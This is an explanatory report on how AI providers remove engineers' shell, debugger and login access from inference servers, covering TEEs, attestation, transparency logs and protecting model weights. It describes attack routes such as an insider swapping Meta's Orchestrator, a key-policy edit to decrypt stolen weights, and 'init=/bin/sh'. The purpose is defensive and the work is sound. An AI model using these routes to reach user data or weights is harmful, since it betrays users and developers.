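# Removing privileged operator access from AI inference servers

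## What operator access is and why AI services try to remove it

Operator access is the access that the people who run a computer service have to its machines. Operators include the provider's own engineers, the staff of any company that hosts the servers, and automated accounts with administrative credentials. Their access is privileged because it lets them do things users cannot, such as run commands on a production machine (one that serves real users), read its memory or change what it records. An AI inference server runs a trained model to answer requests, and its memory holds whatever people have typed to the model. Since 2024 Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon have each built inference services that leave the usual tools for privileged access out of production machines, so that even their own staff should be unable to read what users send.

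### What an engineer can see during an outage

Most privileged access exists so that site reliability engineers (SREs) can keep production services running. They monitor performance, roll out changes and repair what breaks. As Beekley (2022) explained in *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, automation does much of this work but cannot cover every case, especially during an incident, so engineers sometimes need to log in. Google (2024) gave three reasons for having kept remote logins so long: engineers sometimes had to debug a machine directly, they learned how the system's layers fit together by logging in, and the higher-level tools might be down in an unforeseen disaster.

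Suppose a chatbot's servers start returning errors. The engineer on call opens a remote shell, usually over SSH, an encrypted protocol for running commands on another machine, and reads the logs. If the software records only error codes, she learns nothing about users. But error codes often don't explain the fault, so she makes the logs more detailed, and they may then include the text of requests. User data can also leak before a request reaches the inference server. A load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, often decrypts incoming traffic, and Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2024, gives the example of one that logs thousands of requests wholesale during a troubleshooting session.

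Next she attaches a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program and displays its memory. She can then read any request in progress. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, describes how a process on the server's main processor handles the plain text, cuts it into tokens (the numbered word fragments that a model works on) and launches the computation on the graphics processor, or GPU. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* points out that prompts pass through the GPU's memory too. According to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the responses, the model's intermediate calculations and the KV cache, a store of results for text the model has already read, also need protection because they can be in readable form.

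Finally, she copies something off the machine, perhaps a disk backup made before a restart, or a core dump, which is a file of everything a crashed program had in memory. The copy includes user text. She has done nothing improper at any point. On a rented virtual machine, the cloud company that runs the physical host can ordinarily read the memory too, according to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency.

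### Why end-to-end encryption does not solve it

Messaging services such as iMessage dealt with a similar problem through end-to-end encryption. Only the devices at each end hold the keys, so the company carries text it cannot read. But the company also cannot compute anything from that text, which is what an AI service has to do. Its model needs the prompt in readable form. Techniques for computing on encrypted data exist, including homomorphic encryption, but Schneier calls them expensive and esoteric in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*.

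A provider can encrypt a prompt from the user's phone to the particular server that will run the model, as Apple and Meta do, so that the load balancer and the rest of the network cannot read it. That server must hold the key, so the prompt's privacy then depends on who can get into the machine while it is working. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) dispute that protected servers are enough to keep conversations private when chat apps add AI features.

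### The case against break-glass access

A company could keep privileged shell access but disable it by default. Under this arrangement, called break-glass access, staff enable the access during an outage and its use is recorded. In a strict version that Google described in 2024, a site reliability engineer who needs emergency SSH access must give a business reason and get approval from a second authorized person, and the company logs a complete transcript of the session. One person may act alone only when engineers are locked out of the systems altogether.

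Apple argued that AI servers need more than this because it is exceptionally difficult to enforce limits on what someone does in a shell, however carefully a company decides who may open one. Google's experience supports this argument, although Google had kept the access. A shell lets its user run arbitrary code in ways that are hard to audit, and Google concedes that spotting bad commands is "inherently reactive and vulnerable to evasion and obfuscation". A reviewer who checks a transcript the next morning can learn that someone read a prompt, but it is then too late to prevent it.

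Apple's other two arguments apply even if every employee is honest. The first is that an administrator backing up data from a live server during an outage can copy users' data by accident. A second person's approval would not catch the mistake, because the backup was the approved task. The second is that criminals steal credentials. Ransomware gangs routinely target administrators' accounts because those accounts give access to privileged interfaces, and a thief with an engineer's login has the same access as the engineer. Google notes that an intruder with a shell on a production service could alter a running program or steal more credentials to keep their access. Meta lists malicious and compromised insiders together, first among its likely attackers.

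Apple's argument describes what could happen and includes no count of incidents, so it does not establish how often outages expose prompts. The available numbers concern reliability. *Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) attributes many outages to human mistakes, such as typing errors and tests accidentally run against live systems. Zero Touch Prod is Google's programme for making every change by automation, through software that checks it first, or through audited break-glass (emergency) access. Google estimated that the programme could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages the company evaluated. This is a good reason to limit direct human access in routine operation, but it is not evidence for abolishing emergency access, which the programme kept.

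In 2024, Google doubted that it could completely remove access from teams that have to maintain their services. By November 2025 it had done so for one service. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a design that prevents human access to user data even in break-glass emergencies. The two positions are compatible because the earlier one covered all of Google's production systems, including databases, while the later one concerned a purpose-built service that discarded user data at the end of each session and so left engineers much less to recover by hand.

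### The same access exposes the model

An open shell also puts the model's weights at risk. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere without the developer's restrictions. They sit in the same server memory as users' prompts but stay there for as long as the server runs, while each prompt concerns one user and is there for only seconds or minutes. Every server that offers the model holds the same weights, so compromising one machine, or one cluster if the model is too large for a single machine, can be enough to steal them.

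Security advice on protecting weights is therefore similar to advice on protecting privacy. SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND, an American research institute, had recommended that AI companies make protected hardware standard and sharply limit access to weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out design principles for servers that use such hardware. Irregular, as the security company Pattern Labs is now called, presents the approach as protecting both weights and user data. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that if the weights are readable only inside the protected server, a thief has to break the same defences that guard users' questions. This gives AI developers their own reason to shut out operators, even if users don't ask for it.

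### The technology in one example

Removing the shell achieves little if the administrator of the physical machine can read its memory from outside, or if the company can quietly put the shell back. A few techniques address these two problems. Private Processing, an optional service that Meta described in April 2025, uses Meta's servers to summarize a WhatsApp user's unread messages on request.

The messages go into a **trusted execution environment** (TEE), an area that the processor isolates from everything else on the machine. According to ANSSI, the processor fetches encrypted data from memory, decrypts it with a key specific to that workload, works on it, and encrypts the result before writing it back. An administrator who copies the memory from outside the TEE gets encrypted data.

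Meta's TEE is a **confidential virtual machine**, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts its memory to keep the host from reading it. Existing programs run in it unmodified. Because most of the model's arithmetic runs on GPUs, Meta also uses GPUs with a confidential mode. A *node* is either one of these virtual machines or a physical server that runs inference.

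A **measurement** is a cryptographic fingerprint of the software loaded on the node. If someone adds a remote shell to that software, the fingerprint changes.

**Attestation** sends the fingerprint to the user's phone in a report. The hardware signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified, and the phone checks the signature before it sends any messages. A valid signature shows that a genuine TEE is running software with that fingerprint, but not whether the software is safe.

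For that, the phone looks up the measurement in a **transparency log**, a public, append-only list of approved measurements from which nobody can remove an entry unnoticed. A company would have to list a version with a back door publicly before using it. In Meta's design, a third party keeps the log, and Meta promised to publish the software images so that outside researchers could search them for leaks.

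None of these techniques removes shell access. A TEE shuts out the host but doesn't protect against anyone who logs in to the virtual machine inside it. A virtual machine with a login shell can still pass attestation if somebody has approved its measurement. Meta therefore forbids remote shells as a separate step, including shells opened from the host. ANSSI regards the hardware as a useful extra layer that makes attacks harder, but not as secure enough against a hostile administrator who mounts a targeted, active attack. The agency also notes that chip makers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to resist.

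### From Nitro to Private Cloud Compute on Google's servers

The idea is older than the current AI services. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched its Nitro System in 2017 as the layer beneath the servers it rents out. According to Liguori in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, no person or service at AWS can reach data in use on those servers. NCC Group, a security consultancy that AWS engaged to review the architecture, found no gaps in the design that would undermine the company's claims. Nitro blocked AWS's own access, but a business that rented such a server to run a chatbot could still give its own engineers whatever access it liked.

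In June 2024, Apple ruled out privileged operator access to its AI inference servers. Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac, has "no privileged runtime access" as one of its five core requirements. The servers may contain no interface that would let reliability staff bypass the privacy guarantees, even to end an outage, and no way to widen anyone's access while the system runs. The other four require that servers keep no user data after replying, that technology rather than policy enforces the guarantees, that an attacker cannot single out one user, and that outside researchers can verify all of this. Meta's plan for Private Processing, published ten months later, repeated much of this list under nearly the same names. Google's Private AI Compute followed in November 2025, running Gemini models on Google's own chips.

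These were consumer services. Amazon brought the approach to business customers with Mantle, the engine behind Amazon Bedrock, a service through which companies use AI models from several developers. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, published on 23 December 2025, uses Amazon's phrase for a design that gives operators no technical means of reaching user data. All Bedrock models now run on Mantle, according to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. However, under AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* rules, the company keeps traffic to certain models for up to 30 days, and its staff may review some of it.

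In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud, its first use of another company's data centres for the service. Apple had already been locking its own employees out of its own machines, and it now also has to exclude the staff of Google, which owns the data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same five requirements apply on the Intel, NVIDIA and Google hardware used there, with the full set of protections to arrive gradually over a summer preview. Writing for Google, Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) explain in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that the two companies also built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect it.

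The newest additions concern data that stays on the server. On 23 September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) introduced memory that persists between sessions, whereas the original design discarded everything. Google therefore now has to keep its operators away from stored data as well as requests in progress. A day later, *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that Meta was bringing Private Processing to its glasses, also covering both storage and computation.

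## Deciding which people and which access paths to shut out

A company that promises to keep its staff away from users' prompts may mean that it records who looks at them, requires approval before anyone looks, builds machines that nobody can look into, or builds such machines and lets the user's device check that they are built that way. These four levels of protection differ in what a dishonest employee, a thief with an employee's login, or a court could still obtain.

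### Four grades of promise

Under **recorded access**, operators can log in when their work requires it, and the company keeps a record. AWS says it ordinarily limits each operator to the systems an assigned task needs, only while the task lasts, and logs and audits any access to systems that hold customer data. Even with these limits, a dishonest employee can read every prompt on a machine her task requires her to use. A thief using her login can read the same prompts, and the log will show her name. If a court orders the company to collect one user's prompts as they arrive, its staff already have the tools to comply.

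**Approved access** requires a second person to agree to each use, as in Google's strict form of break-glass access. A dishonest employee then needs an accomplice or a believable reason, such as an outage. A stolen login isn't enough by itself, though an approver may grant a routine-looking request without checking it closely. Approval doesn't protect against a court order, because the company can approve the access needed to comply.

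With **removed access**, the provider builds machines that nobody can log in to, and customers have to trust that it has done so. The employee and the thief have no session to abuse, but they can still try to change the machine. Anyone able to release software could restore a login, and customers would have no way to notice. A court can obtain whatever the service stores, but not prompts it has already discarded, and in some countries an order might also require the company to alter its software.

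Under **attested removal**, the customer's device checks the node's measurement against a transparency log before sending anything, so neither an employee nor a thief can restore a login unnoticed. Microsoft's confidential inference service on Azure takes this approach. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service's public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions.

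According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the Model Vault Encrypted service explicitly excludes the company that runs the infrastructure, the software layer that serves the model, the model's supplier, and Cohere itself. Intel Trust Authority, an outside service, checks the hardware's evidence so that Cohere does not verify its own machines.

*Private AI clouds are the future of inference* argues that a subpoena cannot compel access to users' queries in such a system. That is plausible for text a node has processed and discarded, as long as the hardware resists attack, but it doesn't follow for text the service keeps.

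The grade a service needs depends partly on which attackers it has to stop. Researchers often assume an "honest-but-curious" cloud provider, one that runs the agreed software correctly but studies whatever it can see. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes splitting up inference with the help of confidential virtual machines, defends this assumption by arguing that providers have money and reputation to lose. Confidential computing also limits what they can do, and earlier research made the same assumption. But the argument from reputation applies to companies, and it offers little reassurance about an employee with a grudge or a thief who doesn't care about the provider's reputation. The paper leaves defences against attackers who break the rules to future work, but a service that has to guard against insiders needs those defences first.

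### Amazon's Nitro and Mantle

AWS has published a detailed account of removing operator access from the servers it rents out and from its own AI service. On hosts that run the Nitro System, AWS states, no person or system can log in, read the memory of a customer's virtual machine, or access customer data on encrypted disks, whether local or network-attached. Maintenance goes through a limited set of administrative APIs, and AWS authenticates and authorizes each caller, then logs and audits the call. Even its most privileged staff must use these APIs, which accept only defined requests, not arbitrary commands, and give no access to customer data.

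Slides from AWS (2026) list several layers of enforcement. Nitro cards physically separate the host from the path that customers' work takes. The hypervisor, the program that runs the virtual machines, has no shell, SSH or interactive debugging interface. AWS also writes the restriction into its service terms, so customers have a contractual promise as well as technical controls. NCC Group's review provides an outside opinion, but customers can't repeat the review before each request.

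AWS acknowledges that its engineers occasionally can't debug a subtle fault on the machine where it occurs. They then work with the customer, at the customer's request, to reproduce it on dedicated debugging hardware outside production. AWS says this can be less convenient, so it has to hold itself to a higher standard of testing before release.

Nitro alone would not have kept AWS's engineers out of Bedrock, because they could still have logged in to the virtual machine that runs the inference software. Mantle blocks those logins. AWS says no part of Mantle has SSH, serial consoles (text connections that can work when the network doesn't) or Session Manager, AWS's own tool for remote sessions. Mantle is administered through automation and restricted APIs. AWS must sign every update to the inference software, and the service verifies the signature before accepting the update.

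Mantle also uses attestation internally. A security component called NitroTPM produces signed measurements of the machines that handle model weights and run inference on prompts. But the customer's program connects over TLS, the standard web encryption, and AWS describes no step in which the program checks a measurement before sending a prompt, so Mantle belongs in the removed-access grade. A company that builds its own service on rented AWS servers can go further by using AWS's instance attestation to prove to others what software a server is running.

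Bedrock has two endpoints, the addresses to which programs send requests: `bedrock-runtime` and `bedrock-mantle`. Both use the Mantle engine, although only one is named after it, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*. In an earlier 2026 version of that page, AWS said that all Bedrock models benefit from zero operator access, but the current version omits the sentence. AWS still applies the phrase to Bedrock as a whole in its abuse-detection rules, with exceptions for particular models.

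### The copies that Bedrock keeps

Those exceptions matter because locking a node does not protect text that the service stores on purpose. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers must agree to 30-day storage and possible staff review before they can use Claude Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2. For most of OpenAI's models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the traffic that an automated classifier flags, also for up to 30 days. Other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, allow zero retention.

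The requirement for the Fable models comes from their developer, Anthropic. Its *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, in force since 9 June 2026, requires every platform that offers its Mythos-class models to retain prompts and outputs for 30 days for safety purposes. AWS at first also required customers to let it share the text with Anthropic, but it has since dropped that requirement and carries out the review itself.

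Securosis' *AWS destroyed the value proposition for Bedrock* warned in the launch week that sharing prompts with Anthropic put them within reach of the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data from American companies even when it is stored abroad. AWS later ended that sharing, but the legal point still applies because AWS is also an American company and now holds up to a month of conversations that a court could ask for.

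AWS grants zero data retention through 31 December 2026 to large customers eligible for the Enterprise Frontier Safeguards programme. It also plans to let them supply their own storage and encryption keys for the automated checks. Anthropic opened the programme to public testing in November as a way to detect sophisticated misuse without giving up zero retention (*Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta*, 2026).

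### What Google promises about administrators

Google's November 2025 brief on Private AI Compute rules out administrative access to the programs that process user data and claims protection against insiders, whether they act alone or together. The service runs confidential virtual machines on AMD CPUs and the Gemini models on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Google says nobody can open a shell or run arbitrary code on the TPU machines either.

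The TPU machines have a different kind of protection, which Google calls "comparable to a typical TEE" and attributes to hardware named the Titanium Intelligence Enclave. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, however, says that TPUs do not yet support confidential computing. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Google does not call the TPU platform a standard TEE either.

The user's phone and a front-end server attest to each other, and the server then passes the request to the TPU machines that run the model, where the prompt has to be readable. Those machines get credentials only after Google's own systems have compared their software with internal reference values. The phone therefore has evidence about the front end but depends on Google's checks for the TPU machines. In this report's terms, the service combines attested removal at the front with removed access behind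 it. Google also publishes fingerprints of the application software in a ledger before that software serves traffic, and it plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

### Who counts as an operator

It is safer to list every person and program that can read a node's memory or change its behaviour, because job titles are a poor guide to who should be shut out.

The hosting company is one party to shut out, since it can read the memory of an unprotected machine. Anyone with physical access can do the same, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) points out. The host need not be a cloud company. On 2 December, Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership* (2026) announced that customers could run Claude in their own data centres on machines that AWS installs and operates. The customer supplies the building and power, and Anthropic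 owns the weights. Protecting the prompts then means excluding AWS, while protecting the weights means guarding against the customer's own technicians, who can physically reach the machines. Amazon says its Nitro v7 hardware provides zero operator access for both its Trainium chips and NVIDIA's GPUs in these installations.

Even in an ordinary cloud, Nitro by itself doesn't shut out the customer's administrators. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a transcribed conference talk, presents a separate feature for that purpose, Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments without an external network connection. Administrators can also expose data without accessing a node. As Securosis noted, anyone with a suitable key can switch on data retention for a whole account with a single call to Bedrock's API. A customer can block the change with an organization-wide policy, but has to set it up first.

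The decision also has to cover automation accounts, because a provider that replaces login sessions with automation moves its engineers' powers to the accounts that run it. An engineer who can edit the script that such an account executes has the account's access, even if she can't log in. The Nitro rule addresses this by excluding any "system or person" from the hosts and limiting what the remaining APIs can do.

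The same reasoning covers an AI agent that diagnoses faults or deploys software with administrative credentials. Such an agent also creates a new path out of the machine, because everything it reads goes to the model that drives it, which another company may run. Anthropic puts most of its engineering effort on agent security into limiting what an agent can do, through sandboxes, virtual machines and controls on outgoing traffic, instead of supervising each action. It adds that many of the most surprising failures have occurred in these barriers. An agent that can call only a few harmless APIs is much less worrying than one with a shell, even if the shell commands are logged.

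### An inventory for an invented service

Suppose a company called Fernhill runs a chatbot for family lawyers, using its own model on GPU servers rented from a cloud company. The lawyers' questions contain their clients' secrets. Fernhill wants to tell the lawyers that neither its own staff nor the cloud company can read the questions, and the law firms want to be able to check this.

The access paths to consider include profilers, which measure where a program spends its time, and metrics agents, which are small programs that send performance figures to a dashboard. Another is the management controller, a separate computer on the server's circuit board that the host can use to restart or reinstall the machine remotely. Snapshots, which are copies of a virtual machine's disk and sometimes of its memory, are also access paths. "Keys" in the table are those that decrypt prompts or weights.

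| Access path | Who holds it | What it exposes | Grade needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Fernhill's reliability engineers | Prompts, keys and weights | Attested removal |
| Debugger | Reliability engineers and developers | Prompts, keys and weights | Attested removal |
| Profiler | Performance engineers | Timings; prompts if the tool samples memory | Attested removal |
| Log level | Reliability engineers and automation accounts | Prompts; keys if the software logs them by mistake | Attested removal |
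| Metrics agent | Monitoring staff and the agent's supplier | Usage figures; prompts if a field accepts free text | Attested removal of free-text fields |
| Crash dump | Developers who investigate crashes | Prompts, keys and parts of the weights | Attested removal |
| Configuration push | Deployment automation and anyone who edits its files | Nothing directly; a bad setting can expose prompts | Attested removal for settings that affect data; approved access for the rest |
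| Release signing | Release engineers | Nothing directly; a bad release can expose everything | Approved access, with attestation of the finished software |
| Management controller | The cloud company's administrators | Disks and firmware; memory if unprotected | Removed access |
| Hypervisor | The cloud company's administrators | Prompts, keys and weights if memory is unencrypted | Attested removal |
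| Snapshot | Administrators at both companies | Prompts, keys and weights if the copy is readable | Attested removal |
| Physical repair | The cloud company's technicians | Data left on parts; memory under a physical attack | Removed access |

Fernhill can't get the strongest grade everywhere. Somebody has to release its software, so Fernhill keeps that path open but requires a second person's approval and lets the law firms check the result. A node's measurement usually leaves out the management controller's own software and can't show what a technician did inside the open machine. For both, Fernhill relies on the cloud company's design and assurances.

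Removing the shell closes one row of the table. Two other rows, configuration and releases, expose nothing directly, but either could reopen most of the rest. A new setting could make the logs more detailed, and a new release could bring back the shell. Similarly, Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a cloud provider that has blocked logins normally still has a control plane, the administrative interfaces for shutting services down, duplicating them or changing their security policies. Fernhill should therefore ask for limits on the control plane too. It can also ask the cloud company not to install its own management programs inside the virtual machines.

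### Protecting the weights from insiders

The table considers the theft of weights only from a running node. The weights must first be delivered to that node, so the list also has to include the people involved in delivery, who never handle prompts.

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the developer stores the weights encrypted, and a key management service holds the key. When a node starts, it sends the service an attestation containing a fresh public key. The service checks the attestation and returns the decryption key, encrypted so that only this node can open it. An insider who has permission to request decryption, or to change who may request it, can therefore steal the weights without knowing the key.

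In the paper's example, a thief takes over a model owner's AWS administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, and identifies the key that protects them. The thief then gains the right to decrypt them with one edit to the key's policy. Fernhill could lock every node and still lose its model this way, so its inventory needs a row for anyone who can edit that policy.

Who else belongs on the list depends on where the key service runs. The cloud company's own service is the most convenient, but the company can then technically reach the key. Fernhill can remove that risk by running the service on its own machine, but this is difficult to engineer, because a mistake in checking attestations would let an impostor get the key. The third option is to run the service inside the TEE, so that the key never leaves protected memory. This is hard to build, partly because some protected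 virtual machines have no permanent storage for a key.

For the most dangerous models, RAND's five security levels for model weights effectively determine which people and access paths to shut out. The top two levels, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand attackers ranging from leading cyber-capable institutions to the most capable states. They require encryption keys isolated in a TEE, protection against physical attack, and audited, signed code.

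Attackers can also get in through software that Fernhill has stopped using. If an old release has a known flaw and the key service still accepts its measurement, an attacker can start that release, exploit the flaw and ask for the weights. When Fernhill retires a release, it has to make the key service reject that release's measurement. The key service also has to reject any protected environment running in debug mode, since an attacker can watch what happens inside. The list of people to shut out should include those who control the build system, because they could slip malicious code into the node before anyone measures it.

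With weights, unlike prompts, there is also the question of whether to shut out the owner. A developer's staff normally have copies of the model they trained. For models at SL4 or SL5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the developer may want to prevent its own employees from directly accessing the weights, possibly from the start of training. It could train on hardened servers and destroy the unencrypted copy once the protected version is ready, or train inside a TEE. To control later decryption, it could keep the key service offline and connect it only when a node needs to load the model.

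Fernhill has one host and one kind of chip. Anthropic uses Amazon's chips, Google's TPUs and NVIDIA's GPUs across three large clouds, and elsiejang1 argues that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. A developer with several platforms has to repeat the inventory for each one. Each inventory also has to include backups, because one insecure copy of the weights would let an insider bypass the protected servers.

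## Building a server with no shell or debugger

Deleting the shell from a server keeps engineers out only until someone gets new code to run on it. A shell is an ordinary program, so that person can copy one back or write a small program that does the same work. Removing operator access therefore also requires controlling every way code can reach the server.

A package manager, which downloads and installs software, is an obvious route, but others are easy to overlook. An interpreter such as Python will run any script that someone gives it. A model file in Python's pickle format can hold instructions that run when a server loads it, so a doctored model could open a shell. Settings can also carry code. heise's *Writing Help* reported that the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited Meta's Private Processing, had found a way to inject code through environment variables, the named values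 that a program reads when it starts.

A shell is unsafe even on a server that blocks additional programs, because its user can run the programs already there in any combination, and those programs can read files and change settings. Apple's nodes would stop a shell from loading additional programs, but Apple still left the shell out because such open-ended access would give an attacker a broad attack surface.

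### How Apple's node keeps new code out

The original Private Cloud Compute nodes are custom servers with Apple chips, running a hardened subset of the foundations of iOS and macOS. Secure Boot checks the signature on each piece of start-up software before running it, so an operating system modified to add a login service would not start.

The node can run only the programs on a signed list, called a trust cache, which Apple supplies and approves for that specific node. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on the chip, loads the list so that it cannot be changed while the node is running. If an operator copied a shell onto the disk, the node would not run it. Model files get the same integrity protection as code.

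An attacker can also try to avoid the disk by writing machine instructions straight into the memory of a permitted program and making the processor run them. Ordinary software does something similar with just-in-time (JIT) compilation, which produces machine code while a program runs. Apple's node doesn't allow the memory mappings that JIT compilation requires, so nothing can compile or inject new code after start-up. The ban complicates inference, because common machine-learning tools compile some of their code on demand. Apple wrote its own inference software for these nodes, but a company that uses standard tools would have to compile everything in advance.

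Apple also removed the official ways around these rules. On an iPhone, Developer Mode lets a programmer run and debug software that hasn't come through the App Store. A Private Cloud Compute node can't enable it and doesn't include the tools needed for debugging.

The last step deals with whatever a node has written to disk. The Secure Enclave generates new random keys for the data volume at every reboot and never stores them. Restarting the node therefore makes everything on that volume permanently unreadable, including user data left behind by a bug and any files saved by an intruder. Apple can safely let an operator reboot such a node because doing so reveals no data.

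An intruder could still exploit a bug in a program on the list. Apple makes this harder by writing the layers that control and dispatch inference in Swift, a language that prevents many memory errors, and by handling the first stage of each request in a separate address space. The node also periodically replaces the address spaces that hold user data, in case data has stayed in memory by mistake. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists a reward of up to $1,000,000 for a remote attack that runs arbitrary code with arbitrary entitlements, meaning any permissions the attacker wants, which is more access than an engineer would have had through a shell.

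Apple can still add a program to the list. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open-source inference service on standard hardware, objects that in Apple's design the company that runs the service is also the root of trust. Secure Boot would accept an Apple-signed release that included a shell. Apple's answer is the transparency log, where it would have to list such a release publicly.

### Locking a confidential virtual machine

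A company that doesn't make its own chips can get much of the same protection from a confidential virtual machine. The main difference is that the host supplies the machine's disk, devices and console, so the design has to block shells opened from the host as well as over a network.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, last updated 20 October 2026) describes production machines with SSH and console access disabled. Meta starts from CentOS, a version of Linux, and removes every service the machine doesn't need. That leaves the kernel, an attestation program, a few metric collectors and a bridge to VSOCK, a channel between a virtual machine and its host. All network traffic goes over VSOCK through a few controlled paths.

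The virtual machine loads the inference software once, at start-up, in a container (an isolated compartment inside the machine). To run a different version, Meta has to reset the whole machine. Otherwise, a machine could pass attestation with one program and then switch to another. Meta also restarts all these machines regularly and loads models in a weights-only format, because pickle files can run code when they are loaded.

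*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes NCC Group's 115-person-day review of the WhatsApp service for Meta. Several findings concern what an intruder could do after breaking into the virtual machine. The main service ran as root, the account with full control of a Linux system, because the build scripts used root by default. Meta responded by adding the container. Most of the software libraries the auditors checked also lacked standard compiler protections against memory errors. Meta accepted that risk at the time but now says it compiles its inference program with such protections.

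A more serious weakness was that Meta kept the private key for users' encrypted connections in a file inside the same virtual machine that handled requests. An intruder could have copied the key and impersonated the service. The auditors suggested keeping keys in a separate protected module. Meta accepted this risk too, arguing that the key was short-lived and existed only in memory. It later shortened the key's life further by generating a new one for each connection request.

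According to Apple, when it moved Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, it put the attested keys in a dedicated confidential virtual machine that takes no outside input. An intruder who breaks into the machine that reads requests would not find the keys in its memory. On Apple's own chips, the Secure Enclave holds the keys and prevents anyone from copying them out.

Apple added two other protections against break-ins. A dedicated process does the first parsing of each request's network data, which is a natural target because it handles whatever a stranger sends. This process runs in its own namespace, a Linux feature that restricts what a process can see of the rest of the machine. The system also replaces the shared inference software with a fresh copy after it has run for a short time.

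Restarting the inference software often from a clean copy helps against an attack that Bakos Lang and colleagues describe. In Meta's service, a front-end machine called the Orchestrator passes messages to the machines that run the models. The Orchestrator checks the model machines' attestation, but the model machines didn't check the Orchestrator's. An insider could temporarily replace the Orchestrator with a rogue program, send hostile requests until one compromised a model machine, and then restore the real Orchestrator. The real Orchestrator would then send users' messages to the compromised machine without detecting the compromise. With frequent restarts, the insider would have to break in again each time.

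Meta's host monitoring records SSH logins, which suggests that staff can log in to the hosts, though not to the virtual machines on them. On Google Cloud, Apple also bans privileged access to the host and its firmware.

### Building the Linux image

Fernhill, the invented chatbot company, rents its servers, so it would use confidential virtual machines. It should make the disk read-only first, because every later restriction depends on files that an intruder could otherwise edit.

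Linux has a feature for this called dm-verity, which Meta uses. The kernel checks each block of the disk against a stored hash as it reads the block. On Meta's machines, the start-up software holds the hash for the whole disk, and the processor measures that software. Anyone who changes the disk must also change the hash to pass the check, and that alters the measurement. Fernhill will still need some writable space for temporary files, but it should keep that space small. Bakos Lang and colleagues noted that an overlay, a writable layer on top of a read-only disk, covered the machine's entire root filesystem. They reported this as a low risk, which Meta accepted. An overlay can let a program with enough privileges substitute an altered copy of a file for the original until the next restart.

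Fernhill next removes the ways to log in, which are the SSH server, the login prompt on the serial console, and any remote-management agent that the cloud company installs by default. It also has to make the machine halt if start-up fails, because many versions of Linux would otherwise open an emergency shell on the console. Linux also takes instructions from the kernel command line, a string of text that the host can supply, and the instruction `init=/bin/sh` makes the machine start a shell in place of its normal software. Meta's measurement covers the command line, so a host that added this instruction would change the fingerprint.

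Fernhill allows no logins and also turns off process tracing, the kernel feature that debuggers depend on. A Linux security module called Yama can restrict tracing, and its strictest setting prevents debuggers from attaching to any process until the machine restarts. The auditors recommended Yama for Meta's kernel, along with options that remove a device file exposing the machine's physical memory and another file presenting the kernel's memory as a core dump. Meta applied all of the auditors' kernel recommendations except those that would have slowed the machine substantially for little added security.

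Fernhill then deletes the package manager, compilers and download tools. Python is harder to remove because Meta and *OpenPcc* both run their models with vLLM, an open-source inference program that is written largely in Python and can't work without the interpreter. Fernhill can keep vLLM's scripts on the read-only disk and forbid programs stored in the writable space from running, but the interpreter can still read a script stored there. Apple's node is stricter about this. Fernhill should also make the kernel reject unsigned modules, because a module runs with the kernel's privileges and could undo all the other restrictions.

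The *OpenPcc* prototype applies most of these choices. Its image has no SSH, shell, privileged account or package manager, and it exposes a single port for inference and attestation. *OpenPcc* reports measurements of the system's speed and argues that the system is secure, but it doesn't report any attempt to break in.

### The network card in Meta's machines

A host can also add hardware to a virtual machine, and Meta's auditors found that this could open a route out of the protected machines. Meta intended all traffic to go through VSOCK, but when the host presented a virtual network card, the kernel inside the machine detected it and switched it on automatically. The card had no IP address, so ordinary internet connections wouldn't work, but software inside the machine could still have used it to send raw packets. In the auditors' test, the card showed a working one-gigabit link and a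 count of 67,536 packets sent.

The card alone did not let the host read the machine's memory. An attacker would also have needed either code inside the machine to send the data or a flaw in the network driver to exploit through the card. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated the finding a medium risk and listed it among the three most notable of their 21 findings.

They advised Meta to block the cards with udev rules, which tell Linux how to handle new devices, and to make sure the host couldn't add other unexpected hardware, such as USB devices. When they checked again on 10 April 2025, Meta had added rules that prevent the machine from creating any device whose name begins with `eth`, and they marked the finding as fixed. Those rules depend on the name Linux gives the device. Fernhill could instead build its kernel without drivers for network cards or USB, so the machine couldn't operate such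 a device whatever its name.

### Debug modes that a measurement can miss

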